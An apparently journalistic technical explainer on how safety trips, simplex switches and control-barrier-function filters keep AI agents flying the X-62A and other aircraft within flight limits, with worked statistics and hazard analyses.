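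Training rules matter for assurance because they are written requirements that a computer can check. For example, it can go through the records of millions of simulated fights and mark every moment when the jet was below 10,000 feet. Developers can also build the rules into the reward function.

The Defense Department's update, as quoted by DefenseScoop, divides the rules into safety and ethical requirements. The safety requirements covered staying within the flight envelope and avoiding the ground and other aircraft. The ethical requirements covered combat training rules, the zones in which an aircraft may use weapons, and a clear line of fire. The department described the work as coming "in advance of formal verification methods", so the team had tested compliance with the rules but had not proved it.

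Col. James Valpiani, then commandant of the school, said his staff checked the same characteristics in simulation and again in the aircraft, according to Eddins in *The United States Air Force's Focus on AI Research and Development*. The second check is needed because an agent that stays just above the minimum altitude in a simulator may drop below it in a real jet that responds slightly differently.

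Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the AI obeyed all the training rules in the dogfights. Shield AI describes its aim as "near-zero" safety violations, a more modest and believable target for a neural network. Neither source gives the number of simulated fights, the number of violations or an agent's expected failure rate. Without those figures, an airworthiness engineer could accept the method as sensible but could not use the result in a compliance report.

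### How much 21 flights can prove

If each flight has the same probability p that a pilot must take over, and flights are independent, the probability of n flights without a takeover is (1 − p)^n. As in the earlier calculation for flight hours, setting this to 5 per cent gives the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 21 flights, 0.05^(1/21) is about 0.867, so the upper bound on the chance that the agent needs rescuing is about 13 per cent per flight. The record therefore does not rule out an agent that needs rescuing on one flight in eight, since such an agent would have about a 6 per cent chance of completing 21 flights without needing rescue.

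| Flights without a pilot takeover | Upper bound per flight (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The first row is there because the Air Force has not published how many of the 21 flights were dogfights. If three were, the dogfights alone show very little about how often a pilot would have to step in.

If each flight lasted an hour and a half, the 21 flights came to 31.5 hours, and the upper bound is 3/31.5 per hour, or about 9,500 events per 100,000 hours. The worst band on the military probability scale, "frequent", begins at 100 per 100,000 hours. The school would need 3,000 trouble-free hours, or 2,000 such flights, to show that the rate was below even that. The trips and the pilot would keep the crash rate much lower than the takeover rate.

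Even the 13 per cent figure is optimistic, because it holds only if one agent made all 21 flights. Several teams supplied agents and rewrote them between flights, so no single version made close to 21 flights.

The trips stayed the same throughout, so in principle the flights add to the evidence for them. However, a flight tests a trip only if the aircraft reaches a limit. According to the published accounts, no pilot used the safety switch in the dogfights, but the accounts do not give the number of automatic trips. The trips could have disconnected the agent five times in a dogfight without the pilot using the switch. A count of successful trips, like the count of automatic recoveries in the Auto GCAS tests, would be more useful to an airworthiness authority than the number of flights.

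### Permission to test and permission to field

The school needed to show that particular tests were safe on one aircraft, over a controlled range, with a trained pilot ready to take over. A restricted, temporary flight release is enough for that. An air force that wants to field an AI pilot has to show that the design is safe on every aircraft of the type, in every condition in which it plans to use them. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues describe their analysis for a proof-of-concept flight as only a subset of what an operational system would require.

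Taking the pilot out removes the last layer of protection and leaves nobody to take over when a trip disconnects the AI agent. An uncrewed jet then needs another controller that can stabilise it, navigate home, deal with any fault and land. A pilot on board also notices dangers that none of the 200 limits cover, such as another aircraft straying into the test area, and can judge whether the agent should try again.

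An operator on the ground could do some of this over a radio link, but with a delay. In the nose-to-nose passes, the aircraft would have closed almost the whole 2,000 feet during a one-second delay. An enemy may also jam the link. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, doubted that human intervention would be useful in combat at all. "If you try to intervene, you're going to lose," he told a defence conference in December 2023, according to DefenseScoop.

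The smaller flight envelope would also be hard to keep in combat, where the aircraft may need the excluded part to escape a missile. Stopping an agent well short of the jet's limits has little downside on a test aircraft.

The Air Force has already approved an AI agent to fly an uncrewed jet. On 25 July 2023, an agent from its research laboratory flew an XQ-58A Valkyrie for three hours from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Eddins says the X-62A's tests led directly to this flight. An Air Force officer said the flight had proved a "multi-layer safety framework" but did not describe the layers. The laboratory sees X-62A tests and uncrewed flights as successive steps. Chris Ristich, one of its directors, said in a later version of Kohler's 2024 statement that the X-62A is for exploring AI behaviour quickly and that uncrewed flights are for "final validation".

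### AI tests up to late 2026

In May 2024, Kendall rode in the X-62A while an agent flew it at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). His ride was a sign of official confidence, but it added only one flight to the statistics. The safety-filter flights also took place in 2024.

Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026 that its own agent had controlled the aircraft directly for the first time, in the Have Remy project. The agent practised evading missiles over more than 100 test points, according to The Aviationist. Students at the school also assessed new monitoring software that measures how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. The software could address a weakness of the trips, which react to the aircraft's state and may not warn that an agent has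 begun to behave unexpectedly.

The ACE agents had an unrealistic advantage because they received the opponent's position and movement directly as data. In the HAVE HEAT project in April 2026, the school and Lockheed Martin tested an agent that intercepted a live T-38 jet using tracking data from an infrared pod. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. A sensor can lose its target or report the wrong position, so this agent can fail in more ways than the ACE agents could. Limits on the X-62A's own speed or load do not depend on the pod and would still work. Lockheed Martin does not say how often a trip or a pilot stopped the agent, so the 27 intercepts are stronger evidence of the agent's capability than of its safety.

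The school ran a second project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, in the same month. Its engineers installed an agent from outside the usual large contractors and tested software meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operator, as Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades, aligns human researchers*. The team completed ground testing for both projects within three months.

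The Air Force is upgrading the X-62A's mission systems. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) lists a PhantomStrike radar, more computing power and modern networking among the planned additions. The school had hoped to use a symposium in August 2026 to choose three research scenarios for flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028. It received more than 30 proposals, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026), but may not fly them all.

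Agents have also begun to fly more ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was controlling a jet at Eglin, one of a group modified under the VENOM programme. The conversion kit leaves the F-16's core software unchanged, and the pilot moves between human and AI control with a switch. These jets will let DARPA test several agents in the air together, still with a pilot in each cockpit.

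## Safety filters that correct commands

A safety trip that disconnects an agent near the jet's limits, as on the X-62A, would be a disadvantage in combat. If the trip acts at 7 g and developers train the agent to stay at 5 g to avoid it, the agent turns more slowly than an opponent who uses the full 7 g. In a level turn at 250 m/s, a jet changes direction by 11 degrees a second at 5 g and 15.6 degrees a second at 7 g, so the agent needs about 16 seconds to reverse direction and the opponent needs 11.5.

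When a simplex system switches to its backup, the backup pulls up or turns without regard to the mission. A safety filter changes the agent's command only as much as safety requires. If the agent requests 7.5 g and the limit is 7 g, the filter passes on 7 g and leaves the rest of the flying to the agent. Limits on altitude and position are harder to enforce this way, because the jet has to start responding well before it reaches them. Many filters for such limits use a control barrier function, which combines a measure of the safety margin with a rule about how fast that margin may shrink.

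### How fast the margin may shrink

Engineers start by choosing a function h of the aircraft's state that is positive when the aircraft is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a minimum altitude, h can be the height above the floor in metres. The aircraft never crosses the limit if h cannot fall once it reaches zero:

dh/dt ≥ 0 whenever h = 0.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that this condition is not very practical for a filter, because it applies only exactly at the boundary. A jet could dive at any speed until it reached the floor. Engineers therefore apply a rule at every safe height and relax it in proportion to the margin:

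dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive number that they choose. With γ = 0.2 per second, a jet 1,000 m above the floor may descend at up to 200 m/s, at 100 m it may descend at 20 m/s, and at 10 m only at 2 m/s. The fastest descent that the rule allows follows the curve h(t) = h(0)e^(−γt), which approaches zero without ever reaching it. Engineers can replace γh with another function that is zero at h = 0 and rises with h. This choice determines whether the filter steps in early and gently or late and abruptly.

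The rule also has to contain something that the controller can change at once. Pulling the stick raises the load on the wings, which bends the flight path, and only then does the descent slow. At any given instant, the rate of descent is the same whatever the agent commands, so a filter cannot enforce the rule directly. One solution is to define a second margin,

h₂ = h + (1/γ) dh/dt,

which is positive as long as the jet stays within the first rule. Applying the same rule to h₂ gives a condition on acceleration. For a rate of descent w,

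upward acceleration ≥ 2γw − γ²h.

Suppose a jet flying at 250 m/s is 400 m above the floor and descending at 60 m/s. The right-hand side is 24 − 16, or 8 m/s². With the jet's wings level, that takes about 1.8 g, so the filter must command at least that much.

### The closest safe command

Many commands usually satisfy the rule. The filter chooses the one closest to the request by solving an optimisation problem in every control cycle:

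minimise ‖u − u_req‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where u_req is the command that the agent requests, u is the command that the aircraft receives, and h is a margin that the command affects directly, such as h₂. In the example, a request for 1 g becomes 1.8 g, and a request for 3 g passes through unchanged. When the filter controls both load and roll rate, the rule divides the possible pairs of commands along a straight line, and the filter moves an unsafe pair to the nearest point on the safe side. Engineers have to decide what "nearest" means, because one degree per second of roll is not comparable to 1 g of load.

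With one rule and no limits on the commands, the answer is a short formula. With several rules, the computer generally has to search for the answer numerically, unless engineers first merge the margins into one. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, merged three margins, one for another aircraft and two for boundaries in the air, with the formula

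h = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κh₁) + e^(−κh₂) + e^(−κh₃)),

in which h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the three separate margins. The result is a smooth function slightly below the smallest of them. The larger κ is, the closer the approximation. With the value that they used, 0.007 per metre, the formula understates the smallest margin by at most 157 m, so the error is on the cautious side.

### Limited control power

A function h is a valid control barrier function only if the aircraft always has at least one command that satisfies the rule. Limits on how hard the aircraft can turn or pull up make such functions difficult to find.

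Suppose the same jet, flying at 250 m/s, is 1,000 m above the floor in a 53-degree dive, so that it descends at 200 m/s. With γ = 0.2, the first rule only just allows this. The condition on acceleration then requires 40 m/s² upwards, which takes about 7.4 g. If the aircraft can pull only 5 g, the optimisation has no solution, even though the jet can still recover. By the formula for the simplex example, a 5 g pull-up from this dive with a one-second delay needs about 840 m of height.

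Engineers could lower γ to 0.1. But the filter would then limit the jet to 40 m/s of descent at 400 m, a dive of only 9 degrees, even though the 5 g backup could pull it out of a 30-degree dive at 338 m. With a simple h, the filter therefore either requires more than the aircraft can do or rules out a lot of safe flying. In principle, engineers can calculate the largest safe set by solving a partial differential equation, but this is impractical for models with many variables.

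A poor choice of h can also produce absurd commands. Molnar and colleagues simulated a jet approaching a geofence, an aerial boundary it must not cross. Their first margin combined position and velocity, like the second margin in the altitude example. Forward acceleration and pitching change the velocity directly, but rolling changes it only later, when the banked jet begins to turn. The filter therefore never rolled the jet. Instead, it slowed the jet towards a stop in mid-air in front of the fence, which met the mathematical condition but is impossible for an aeroplane.

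The researchers corrected this with a method called backstepping, which adds the rate of turn to the margin so that the filter can also use roll. The simulated jet then turned away from the fence. The researchers still did not formally account for limits on the commands, and they tuned the filter's parameters until the commands looked reasonable.

### Guardrails

Guardrails is a filter that, like some simplex monitors, simulates a backup manoeuvre in flight instead of using a formula for the safe set. As *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* explains, it takes the smallest safety margin along the simulated path:

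h_I = min{smallest h along the path, h_b at the end of the path}.

Here h_b is a separate margin that shows whether the manoeuvre has ended in a condition the aircraft can hold. If h_I is positive, the backup can still keep the aircraft safe.

The backup is a level 180-degree turn to the left or right, whichever is shorter. At a bank angle φ, a level turn needs a load factor of 1/cos φ and has a radius of V²/(g tan φ). A jet at 250 m/s in a 60-degree bank therefore pulls 2 g and turns with a radius of about 3.7 km. If it is flying straight at a fence, it needs that distance to turn parallel to the fence, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn.

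Guardrails then blends the pilot's request with the backup's command:

u = (1 − λ)u_req + λu_b, with λ = exp(−βh_I) while h_I is positive and λ = 1 otherwise.

β sets how close the aircraft gets to the limit before the backup command begins to dominate. Suppose β is 2, the pilot pushes the nose down with a request for 0.2 g, and the backup command is 1.5 g. As the aircraft nears the limit, the filtered command shifts toward 1.5 g. Engineers can choose how to scale the margin. In the geofence flights, it was based on the time left before the aircraft reached the fence.

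| Smallest margin h_I | Backup's share λ | Command sent to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.20 g |
| 1 | 13.5% | 0.38 g |
| 0.5 | 36.8% | 0.68 g |
| 0.1 | 81.9% | 1.26 g |
| 0 | 100% | 1.50 g |

The safety proof depends on the last row, where the aircraft is at the edge of the safe set and the backup has full control. By definition, the backup can keep the aircraft inside the set from there. Limited control power is no longer an obstacle, because a blend of two commands within the aircraft's limits is also within them. The computer also doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem.

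The disadvantage is that λ depends on the aircraft's state and not on the request, so Guardrails can weaken a command that would help. If the pilot in the example requests 4 g at a margin of 0.1 to climb away from the floor, the formula reduces the command to about 1.95 g. An optimising filter would not change the request because it is already safe. Guardrails returns control only as the margin grows.

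### The September 2024 flights

The US Air Force Test Pilot School and the developers flew Guardrails on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024, and the developers published the results in March 2026. The team completed 14 test points in five flights. A human pilot flew all of them and tried to break the limits. The paper's introduction also mentions supervising AI-based controllers, but no learned controller gave commands in these flights. The developers believe the tests were the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

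In the load test, the pilot pulled hard on the stick with limits set at 0.2 g and 4 g. Guardrails enforced these limits by capping the command, without blending. The measured load still went past them by fractions of a g because the jet's response is more complicated than the model assumes.

The team set an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The jet stayed between them when the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then descend through the floor. The backup's share of the command never reached 100 per cent, so the pilot always had some control. But while the pilot pushed against the floor, the jet rose and fell gently. As it sank, the backup's share grew and raised it. As it rose, that share shrank and the pilot's downward command regained weight. A steeper blending function would reduce this oscillation, but the developers preferred to leave the pilot more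 authority. They also found that the filter began to act relatively far from the floor.

The geofence tests required Guardrails to coordinate load and roll. In one, the pilot rolled aggressively towards the fence for about 25 seconds, but the backup was almost fully in control and the jet continued parallel to the fence. The final tests combined all three kinds of limit. In one, the pilot attacked the fence, flew away, and returned in a 75-degree bank with the nose down. The jet reached the fence and the floor at about the same time. When the pilot pulled up hard, Guardrails allowed the climb but capped the command at 4 g. In another test, the pilot attacked repeatedly over ten minutes.

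The developers report success in all 14 tests. By the same calculation as for the 21 ACE flights, this gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 19 per cent of such tests would fail. Engineers learn more from a deliberate attack than from an uneventful flight, because an attack forces the filter to act. But the developers did not count overshoots in load as failures. If 4 g were a structural limit, an engineer would have to record the overshoots as violations. A programme could set the filter's cap below the true limit, and the developers suggest such a margin.

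The aircraft model is a more serious limitation. It treats the jet as a point with eight variables, sets angle of attack and sideslip to zero, and leaves out wind. Guardrails did not control airspeed, and the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests. The developers propose limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this. They designed the backup turn for an upright aircraft, banked less than 90 degrees. A jet in a dogfight may be upside down, or slow and at a high angle of attack, so the flights do not show that Guardrails would work in those conditions. To handle wind, Hobbs and colleagues describe a stricter barrier rule that must hold for every disturbance within a stated range. This strengthens the guarantee but makes the filter more cautious.

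### A filter over a neural network

The main evidence on filtering a learned controller's commands comes from the 2024 simulation study by Molnar and colleagues. They used a model of the X-62A based on flight-test data and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to hold a given altitude, heading and speed. When the network flew the simulated jet towards another aircraft, the filter corrected the network's commands for power, roll rate and load so that the jet avoided a collision.

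The software also monitored limits on angle of attack, load, speed and control-surface movement, and stopped the simulation if the jet exceeded one. The researchers tuned the filter until this no longer happened. Tuning did not guarantee those limits, so the jet might have exceeded one in a different encounter. The researchers tested the filter on the detailed model only for collision avoidance. The geofence simulations used a simpler model and a conventional controller.

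Neither the flights nor the simulation tested the filter on a network whose task involved pushing the limits. In the flights, a human pilot tried hard to break a real jet's limits. The simulation used a network as the controller, but its task was level flight, which did not require approaching the limits. A combat agent might push against them constantly. A human pilot can also adapt when the jet resists, while a network trained without the filter may react badly when the aircraft stops following its commands. Developers can include the filter in training, but Hobbs and colleagues describe how best to do so as an open research question.

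### Smoother blending

van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, reproduced the oscillation in a simulated jet flying along a geofence at 200 m/s. The backup's share switched between 0 and 100 per cent, and the jet rolled back and forth. Two of the Guardrails developers took part in this study, which proposes a remedy. Instead of setting λ by a fixed curve, the new filter calculates the smallest share of the backup command that satisfies the barrier rule at every checked point on the simulated path.

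Suppose that at one point the requested command misses the rule by 3 units and the backup command satisfies it with 5 to spare. The backup's share must then be at least 3/(3 + 5), or 37.5 per cent. The filter calculates this minimum share for each point and uses the largest. In the simulation, the jet flew smoothly along the fence.

The improvement requires more computing. For a model with eight variables, plain blending integrates eight equations to simulate the backup path. The new filter integrates 24, because it also calculates how the path would change under each of the two commands. A filter that searches freely for the closest safe command integrates 72 and then solves an optimisation problem with many constraints. The new filter is less flexible than the free search, since it blends load and roll in the same proportion and cannot correct one without changing the other.

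### Where to put the filter

A filter can also interfere with the flight control system that keeps the jet stable. Engineers design that system with stability margins, which measure how far the aircraft's response can differ from the model before control becomes unstable. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) works through a simple example in which the filter changes the controller's output. Without the filter, control stayed stable even if the response was up to about 2.5 times too strong or too weak (a gain margin of 8 decibels), or lagged by up to 47 degrees of a cycle. Both margins fell to zero while the filter was correcting commands at a limit.

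The simulated system still stayed within its limits and reached its target, so zero margin did not mean an immediate loss of control. But an authority that approved the flight control system because of its margins could not rely on them as evidence while the filter was active, which is when the aircraft is closest to danger.

Autenrieb and colleagues propose putting the filter before the flight control system, so that it changes the request but not the control law. They expect this to let engineers add a filter to an existing aircraft without recertifying the original controller. A filter in this position can still affect stability because its corrections depend on the aircraft's state, so the researchers derive a condition that keeps the effect within bounds. They tested the idea on a simulated missile. Guardrails already works at a similar level. It changes requests for load and roll rate,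 and the X-62A's own software moves the control surfaces.

### Verifying a filter or a switch

Hobbs and colleagues describe an authority's problem as "who checks the checker?" Supporters of simplex answer that simple switching logic and a planned backup, such as Auto GCAS's single recovery manoeuvre, are easier to verify.

A blended filter, unlike a switch, leaves the unverified controller some influence over the aircraft near the limit. In the example with β = 2, the controller's request makes up 18 per cent of the blend at a margin of 0.1. As with simplex, the safety proof still holds after developers retrain the network. But the proof does not rule out oscillation, which depends on how the network and the backup interact, so retraining could introduce it. Engineers would have to test each new version together with the filter.

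It is also harder to show that an optimising filter will always finish within the control cycle, because an ordinary numerical search can take a different number of steps each time. Van Wijk and colleagues warn that certification requirements may rule out large searches of this kind in flight. The search can also fail to find a safe command, and Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for that case. A programme that chose an optimising filter to avoid switching would then have to verify the switch to the backup as well as the filter.

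Filters have an advantage over conventional simplex systems when an aircraft must stay at a limit for a long time or respect several limits at once. Guardrails kept a jet beside a geofence and above an altitude floor while the pilot tried to cross both, and it kept the pilot in the loop. A simplex system would have given its backup controller full control of the aircraft each time.

A programme could use both a filter and a switch. One aim of the load test was to keep the X-62A's safety trips from activating, and the same arrangement could work on a combat aircraft. The filter would keep the AI pilot inside its working limits, and a simple, fully verified switch with slightly wider limits would catch any failure of the filter. Engineers could then argue for a lower assurance level for the filter, provided that its faults could not also disable the switch. The two sets of limits would have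 to be far enough apart that ordinary overshoots did not trigger the switch, and the AI pilot could not use the space between them. For a first approval, a switch alone is easier to justify, and the extra work of verifying a filter makes sense mainly if the mission depends on flying at the limit.

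## What a monitor needs to protect the aircraft

Every guarantee from a simplex switch or a safety filter depends on five conditions. The monitor must have accurate data on the aircraft's state, predict the aircraft's motion with an adequate model and finish calculating in time. Recovery must be possible, and engineers must be able to express the danger as a limit, such as a minimum height. If any condition fails, the aircraft can crash even though the switch or filter works as designed.

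### The Have Leash hazard analysis

In 2022 the Air Force Research Laboratory published a study of how such protection could fail in Have Leash, a hypothetical test in which a neural network flies a jet into formation with a crewed leader. The jet would be the X-62A or a Learjet with similar test equipment. A safety filter would correct the network's commands to prevent a collision and keep the jet inside a geofence. The safety trips and a safety pilot would provide further protection.

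Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for accidents caused by broken parts and also for those that can happen when every part works, for example if one program sends a speed in feet per second and another reads it as knots. In STPA, analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls the aircraft, including every command and all the feedback. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early or late, or to continue it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they look for the causes of each unsafe control action and write a safety requirement for each cause.

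One unsafe control action in Have Leash is that the filter passes on a command that takes the jet too close to its leader. This could happen if a faulty position report places the leader 200 feet ahead of its true position. The filter would then overestimate the gap by 200 feet and let the network close in. The filter is therefore required to check whether each report is reasonable, given earlier reports and the limits of the aircraft. If a report isn't reasonable, the filter must alert the safety pilot that it has failed. The pilot is also required to compare the instruments with the view from the cockpit.

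The reasonableness check works better for sudden errors than for gradual ones. If reports arrive ten times a second and the leader seems to jump 60 m between two of them, it would have to be flying at 600 m/s, so the filter can reject the report. An error that grows by 1 m every second could pass every check and reach 60 m after a minute, and only the pilot's view would then reveal it.

The analysis also exposed gaps in the design, so the researchers added feedback signals that tell the crew, for example, which controller is in command. They also required the cockpit interface to check a new geofence before sending it to the filter, because the jet might already be too close to the boundary to stay inside. Their list of 14 common causes includes a loss of GPS, which could bring the jet too close to its leader, take it out of its airspace and disrupt the test.

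Seven of the 16 requirements for the filter's output rely at least partly on the people on board, so an uncrewed jet would need another way to meet each of those seven. The study assumes daylight, good weather and no enemy. It gives no failure rates and leaves designers to decide how many missed dangers and false alarms are acceptable.

### Faults that the network and the monitor share

In Have Leash, the same position reports go to the network, the filter, the safety trips and the pilot's instruments, so one bad report can cause errors in all of them. For the jet in the 30-degree dive, the 5 g backup needs 338 m of height, and the monitor switches to it at 340 m above the floor. If the altimeter reads 100 m too high, the monitor switches at a true height of 240 m, and the jet drops 98 m below the floor.

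Shared faults can also dominate the overall risk. If a network issues a dangerous command once per 100 hours and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of them, the expected rate is one loss per million hours. As with the X-62A's trips and safety pilot, this assumes that the failures are independent. If a sensor fault that misleads both the network and the monitor destroys a jet once per 100,000 hours, it adds ten losses per million hours:

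losses per hour = (1/100 × 1/10,000) + 1/100,000 = 11 per million.

| Design | Losses per million hours |
|---|---|
| No shared fault | 1 |
| Shared sensor fault | 11 |
| Shared fault, monitor ten times better | 10.1 |
| Shared fault, network ten times better | 10.1 |
| Shared fault, second sensor that catches 99% of sensor faults | 1.1 |

The shared fault raises the total elevenfold, which moves the risk from serious to high on the military scale. Improving the network or the monitor barely helps, while a second sensor removes most of the added risk. The second sensor should work on a different principle, because two identical altimeters can have the same software error. For example, a radar altimeter can check a height calculated from GPS and a terrain map.

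Hobbs and colleagues recommend a separate failure monitor that checks for missing or outdated signals and stops the safety system from acting on them. Without such checks, a failed navigation system could make Auto GCAS roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. An uncrewed jet also needs a backup that can fly on the remaining sensors.

Another approach is to make the monitor allow for a range of possible states. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), a network estimates a taxiing aircraft's position and heading from camera images. The method uses test data to turn each estimate into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and the shield permits only actions that are safe for every state in the set. This probability holds only if the new images resemble the test data, which an enemy can prevent. *GUARDIAN* (2026) addresses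 deliberate attacks on perception. In its simulation, small changes to the observations made an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s without a filter break its safety limit. Allowing for such errors leaves less room to manoeuvre. If the diving jet's height could be wrong by 30 m, its monitor would have to switch 30 m higher.

### Checking perception as well as control

A monitor that checks only commands relies on the aircraft's estimated state being correct. Zheng and colleagues point out that such a monitor is only as valid as the representations it reads. This dependence matters most when a neural network produces the estimate.

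Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three types of perception monitor in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, and tried them on runway detection during landing. An operating-conditions monitor checks, for example, whether the fog is thicker than the network's designers allowed for. An out-of-distribution monitor rejects images unlike the training data, such as a snow-covered runway if the network was trained only on clear ones. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks for abnormal behaviour in the network's internal values or outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor of this last type, which discards an estimate unless the network has found enough features relevant to the task. These monitors can show that an estimate is doubtful but cannot replace it, so the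 aircraft must either measure its position another way or abandon the landing.

A separate, simpler detector gives the monitor its own evidence. An earlier design for driverless cars, Perception Simplex, uses a conventional program to find obstacles in data from LiDAR, a laser range sensor. Engineers can prove that the program detects any obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. They can then calculate a safe speed. If the program is certain to detect a given obstacle at 40 m and the car brakes at 8 m/s², the car can stop in time from about 25 m/s, or slightly less once reaction time is included. When the neural network misses an obstacle, the safety program applies the brakes.

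The safety program cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it also brakes for harmless ones. In May 2026, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues proposed in *Synergistic Simplex* that the safety program use the neural network's lane detection. Safety standards normally forbid a verified component to rely on unverified information. They argue this is acceptable because lane detection and obstacle detection do not feed into each other. If the network misses an obstacle, the error therefore cannot corrupt the lane estimate, and the safety program still catches the obstacle. The same argument rules out using a network that processes the data before obstacle detection, because its error could hide an obstacle from both detectors.

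The simulation tests covered three designs, with ten runs for each design and scenario. In every run, the neural network failed to react to a stationary obstacle.

| | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in a nearby lane: runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

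No car hit the obstacle in the nearby lane. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both protected designs stopped safely but never finished the route. In a separate simulation, the safety program sent the obstacle's position to the planning software so the car could steer around it, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs.

The safety claim rests more on the proof than on these few runs, and the proof assumes that sensors never fail, obstacles do not move towards the car and lane detection is correct. If lane and obstacle detection fail together, Synergistic Simplex is riskier than its predecessor, Perception Simplex. Suppose a lane error leads to an unsafe decision 20 per cent of the time, an undetected obstacle does so 90 per cent of the time, and a lane error misleads the safety program half the time. Under the researchers' formula, the chance of an unsafe decision when both fail is 20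 per cent with Perception Simplex, 56 per cent with Synergistic Simplex and 92 per cent with no safety program. A joint failure is plausible because both kinds of detection came from one driving model that used the same sensors.

The separate detector is the useful part for a combat jet. A conventional radar program could check for an aircraft ahead while a neural network identified its type. The other parts are harder to transfer because a jet cannot brake to a stop and other aircraft move fast.

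### A wrong model or a late answer

Even with perfect sensors, the monitor's model of what the jet can do can be wrong. If ice or battle damage limits the diving jet to a 4 g pull-up, it needs 410 m of height instead of 338 m. A monitor that still switches at 340 m lets it sink about 70 m below the floor. Smaller model errors are normal, and in the Guardrails flights they let the load exceed its limits by fractions of a g.

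Hobbs and colleagues warn that a more detailed model can predict less accurately than a simple one. The monitor can instead allow for a range of responses, as a filter can allow for wind. A monitor that allowed for any pull-up between 4 g and 5 g would switch at 410 m, so an undamaged jet would lose 70 m of usable height. Engineers could keep more of that height by measuring the jet's response in flight and widening the buffer only when the response weakened, but they would then have to verify the measurement too.

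The monitor also has to finish on time. If its calculation stalls for half a second, the diving jet loses another 62 m of altitude. The monitor's longest run time matters more than its average. A monitor that usually takes 8 milliseconds fits into a 20-millisecond control cycle, but it will be late if complex terrain sometimes makes it take 25.

Have Leash requires the filter to finish within part of each cycle and to use the same clock as the network and the aircraft. If the filter sends no command, control passes to the safety pilot. An uncrewed jet could instead fly a stored recovery, as in Black-Box Simplex. A separate timer would start the recovery if the main monitor missed its deadline.

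### When no recovery is left

A monitor cannot save a jet that is already outside its safe set. In Have Leash, this could happen if the crew switched the filter off, let the jet get too close to its leader and switched the filter on again. The researchers require the interface to check for this before the filter comes back on. If the filter still cannot find a safe command, it alerts the pilot.

Another aircraft's movements can also make a recovery manoeuvre fail. Suppose two jets are approaching head-on, each at 250 m/s. A level 5 g turn accelerates a jet sideways at about 48 m/s², which moves it 150 m off its original path in 2.5 seconds. If the other jet flies straight, the monitor can wait until the two are about 1,250 m apart before starting the turn and still get that 150 m of separation, ignoring delays. If the other jet turns to match, it can cancel the separation, so the monitor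 can't rely on the turn to prevent a collision.

Have Leash avoids this problem because the leader flies a planned manoeuvre and may deviate from it only within set bounds. For combat, engineers can assume a maximum turn rate for the opponent and keep the jets further apart, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption. Hobbs and colleagues also mention a method for minimising damage when a collision is inevitable. An uncrewed jet could use it to steer away from a crewed one or from people on the ground.

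### Conflicts between monitors

Adding monitors can create new failures. Suppose the Have Leash filter commands a 7.5 g turn to avoid the leader, but a safety trip acts at 7 g. The trip disconnects both the network and the filter mid-turn, and the safety pilot takes over a jet that may still be on a collision course. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues therefore require the filter to work within the trips' limits, but they do not specify how large the gap between the two sets of limits should be.

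Ground avoidance, collision avoidance and a geofence can also require different manoeuvres, which designers can handle with a fixed order of priority or one combined system. Designers face a similar choice when protecting a group of aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs, 2023) compared centralised with decentralised protection for a group of spacecraft. The centralised system could assure safety in all the randomised simulations, but the decentralised system could not in some of them.

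That result favours coordination, though random simulations cannot prove that no failing case exists. Centralised protection for a group of jets would also need a reliable data link, which an enemy may jam. Each jet therefore still needs protection that works on its own, perhaps with wider separation when the link fails.

### Needless and dangerous recoveries in combat

Widening every buffer would reduce missed dangers but cause more false alarms. A monitor that runs 50 times a second makes 30,000 checks in a ten-minute fight. If each check independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm during the fight is 3 per cent. If the chance per check is one in 100,000, that rises to 26 per cent.

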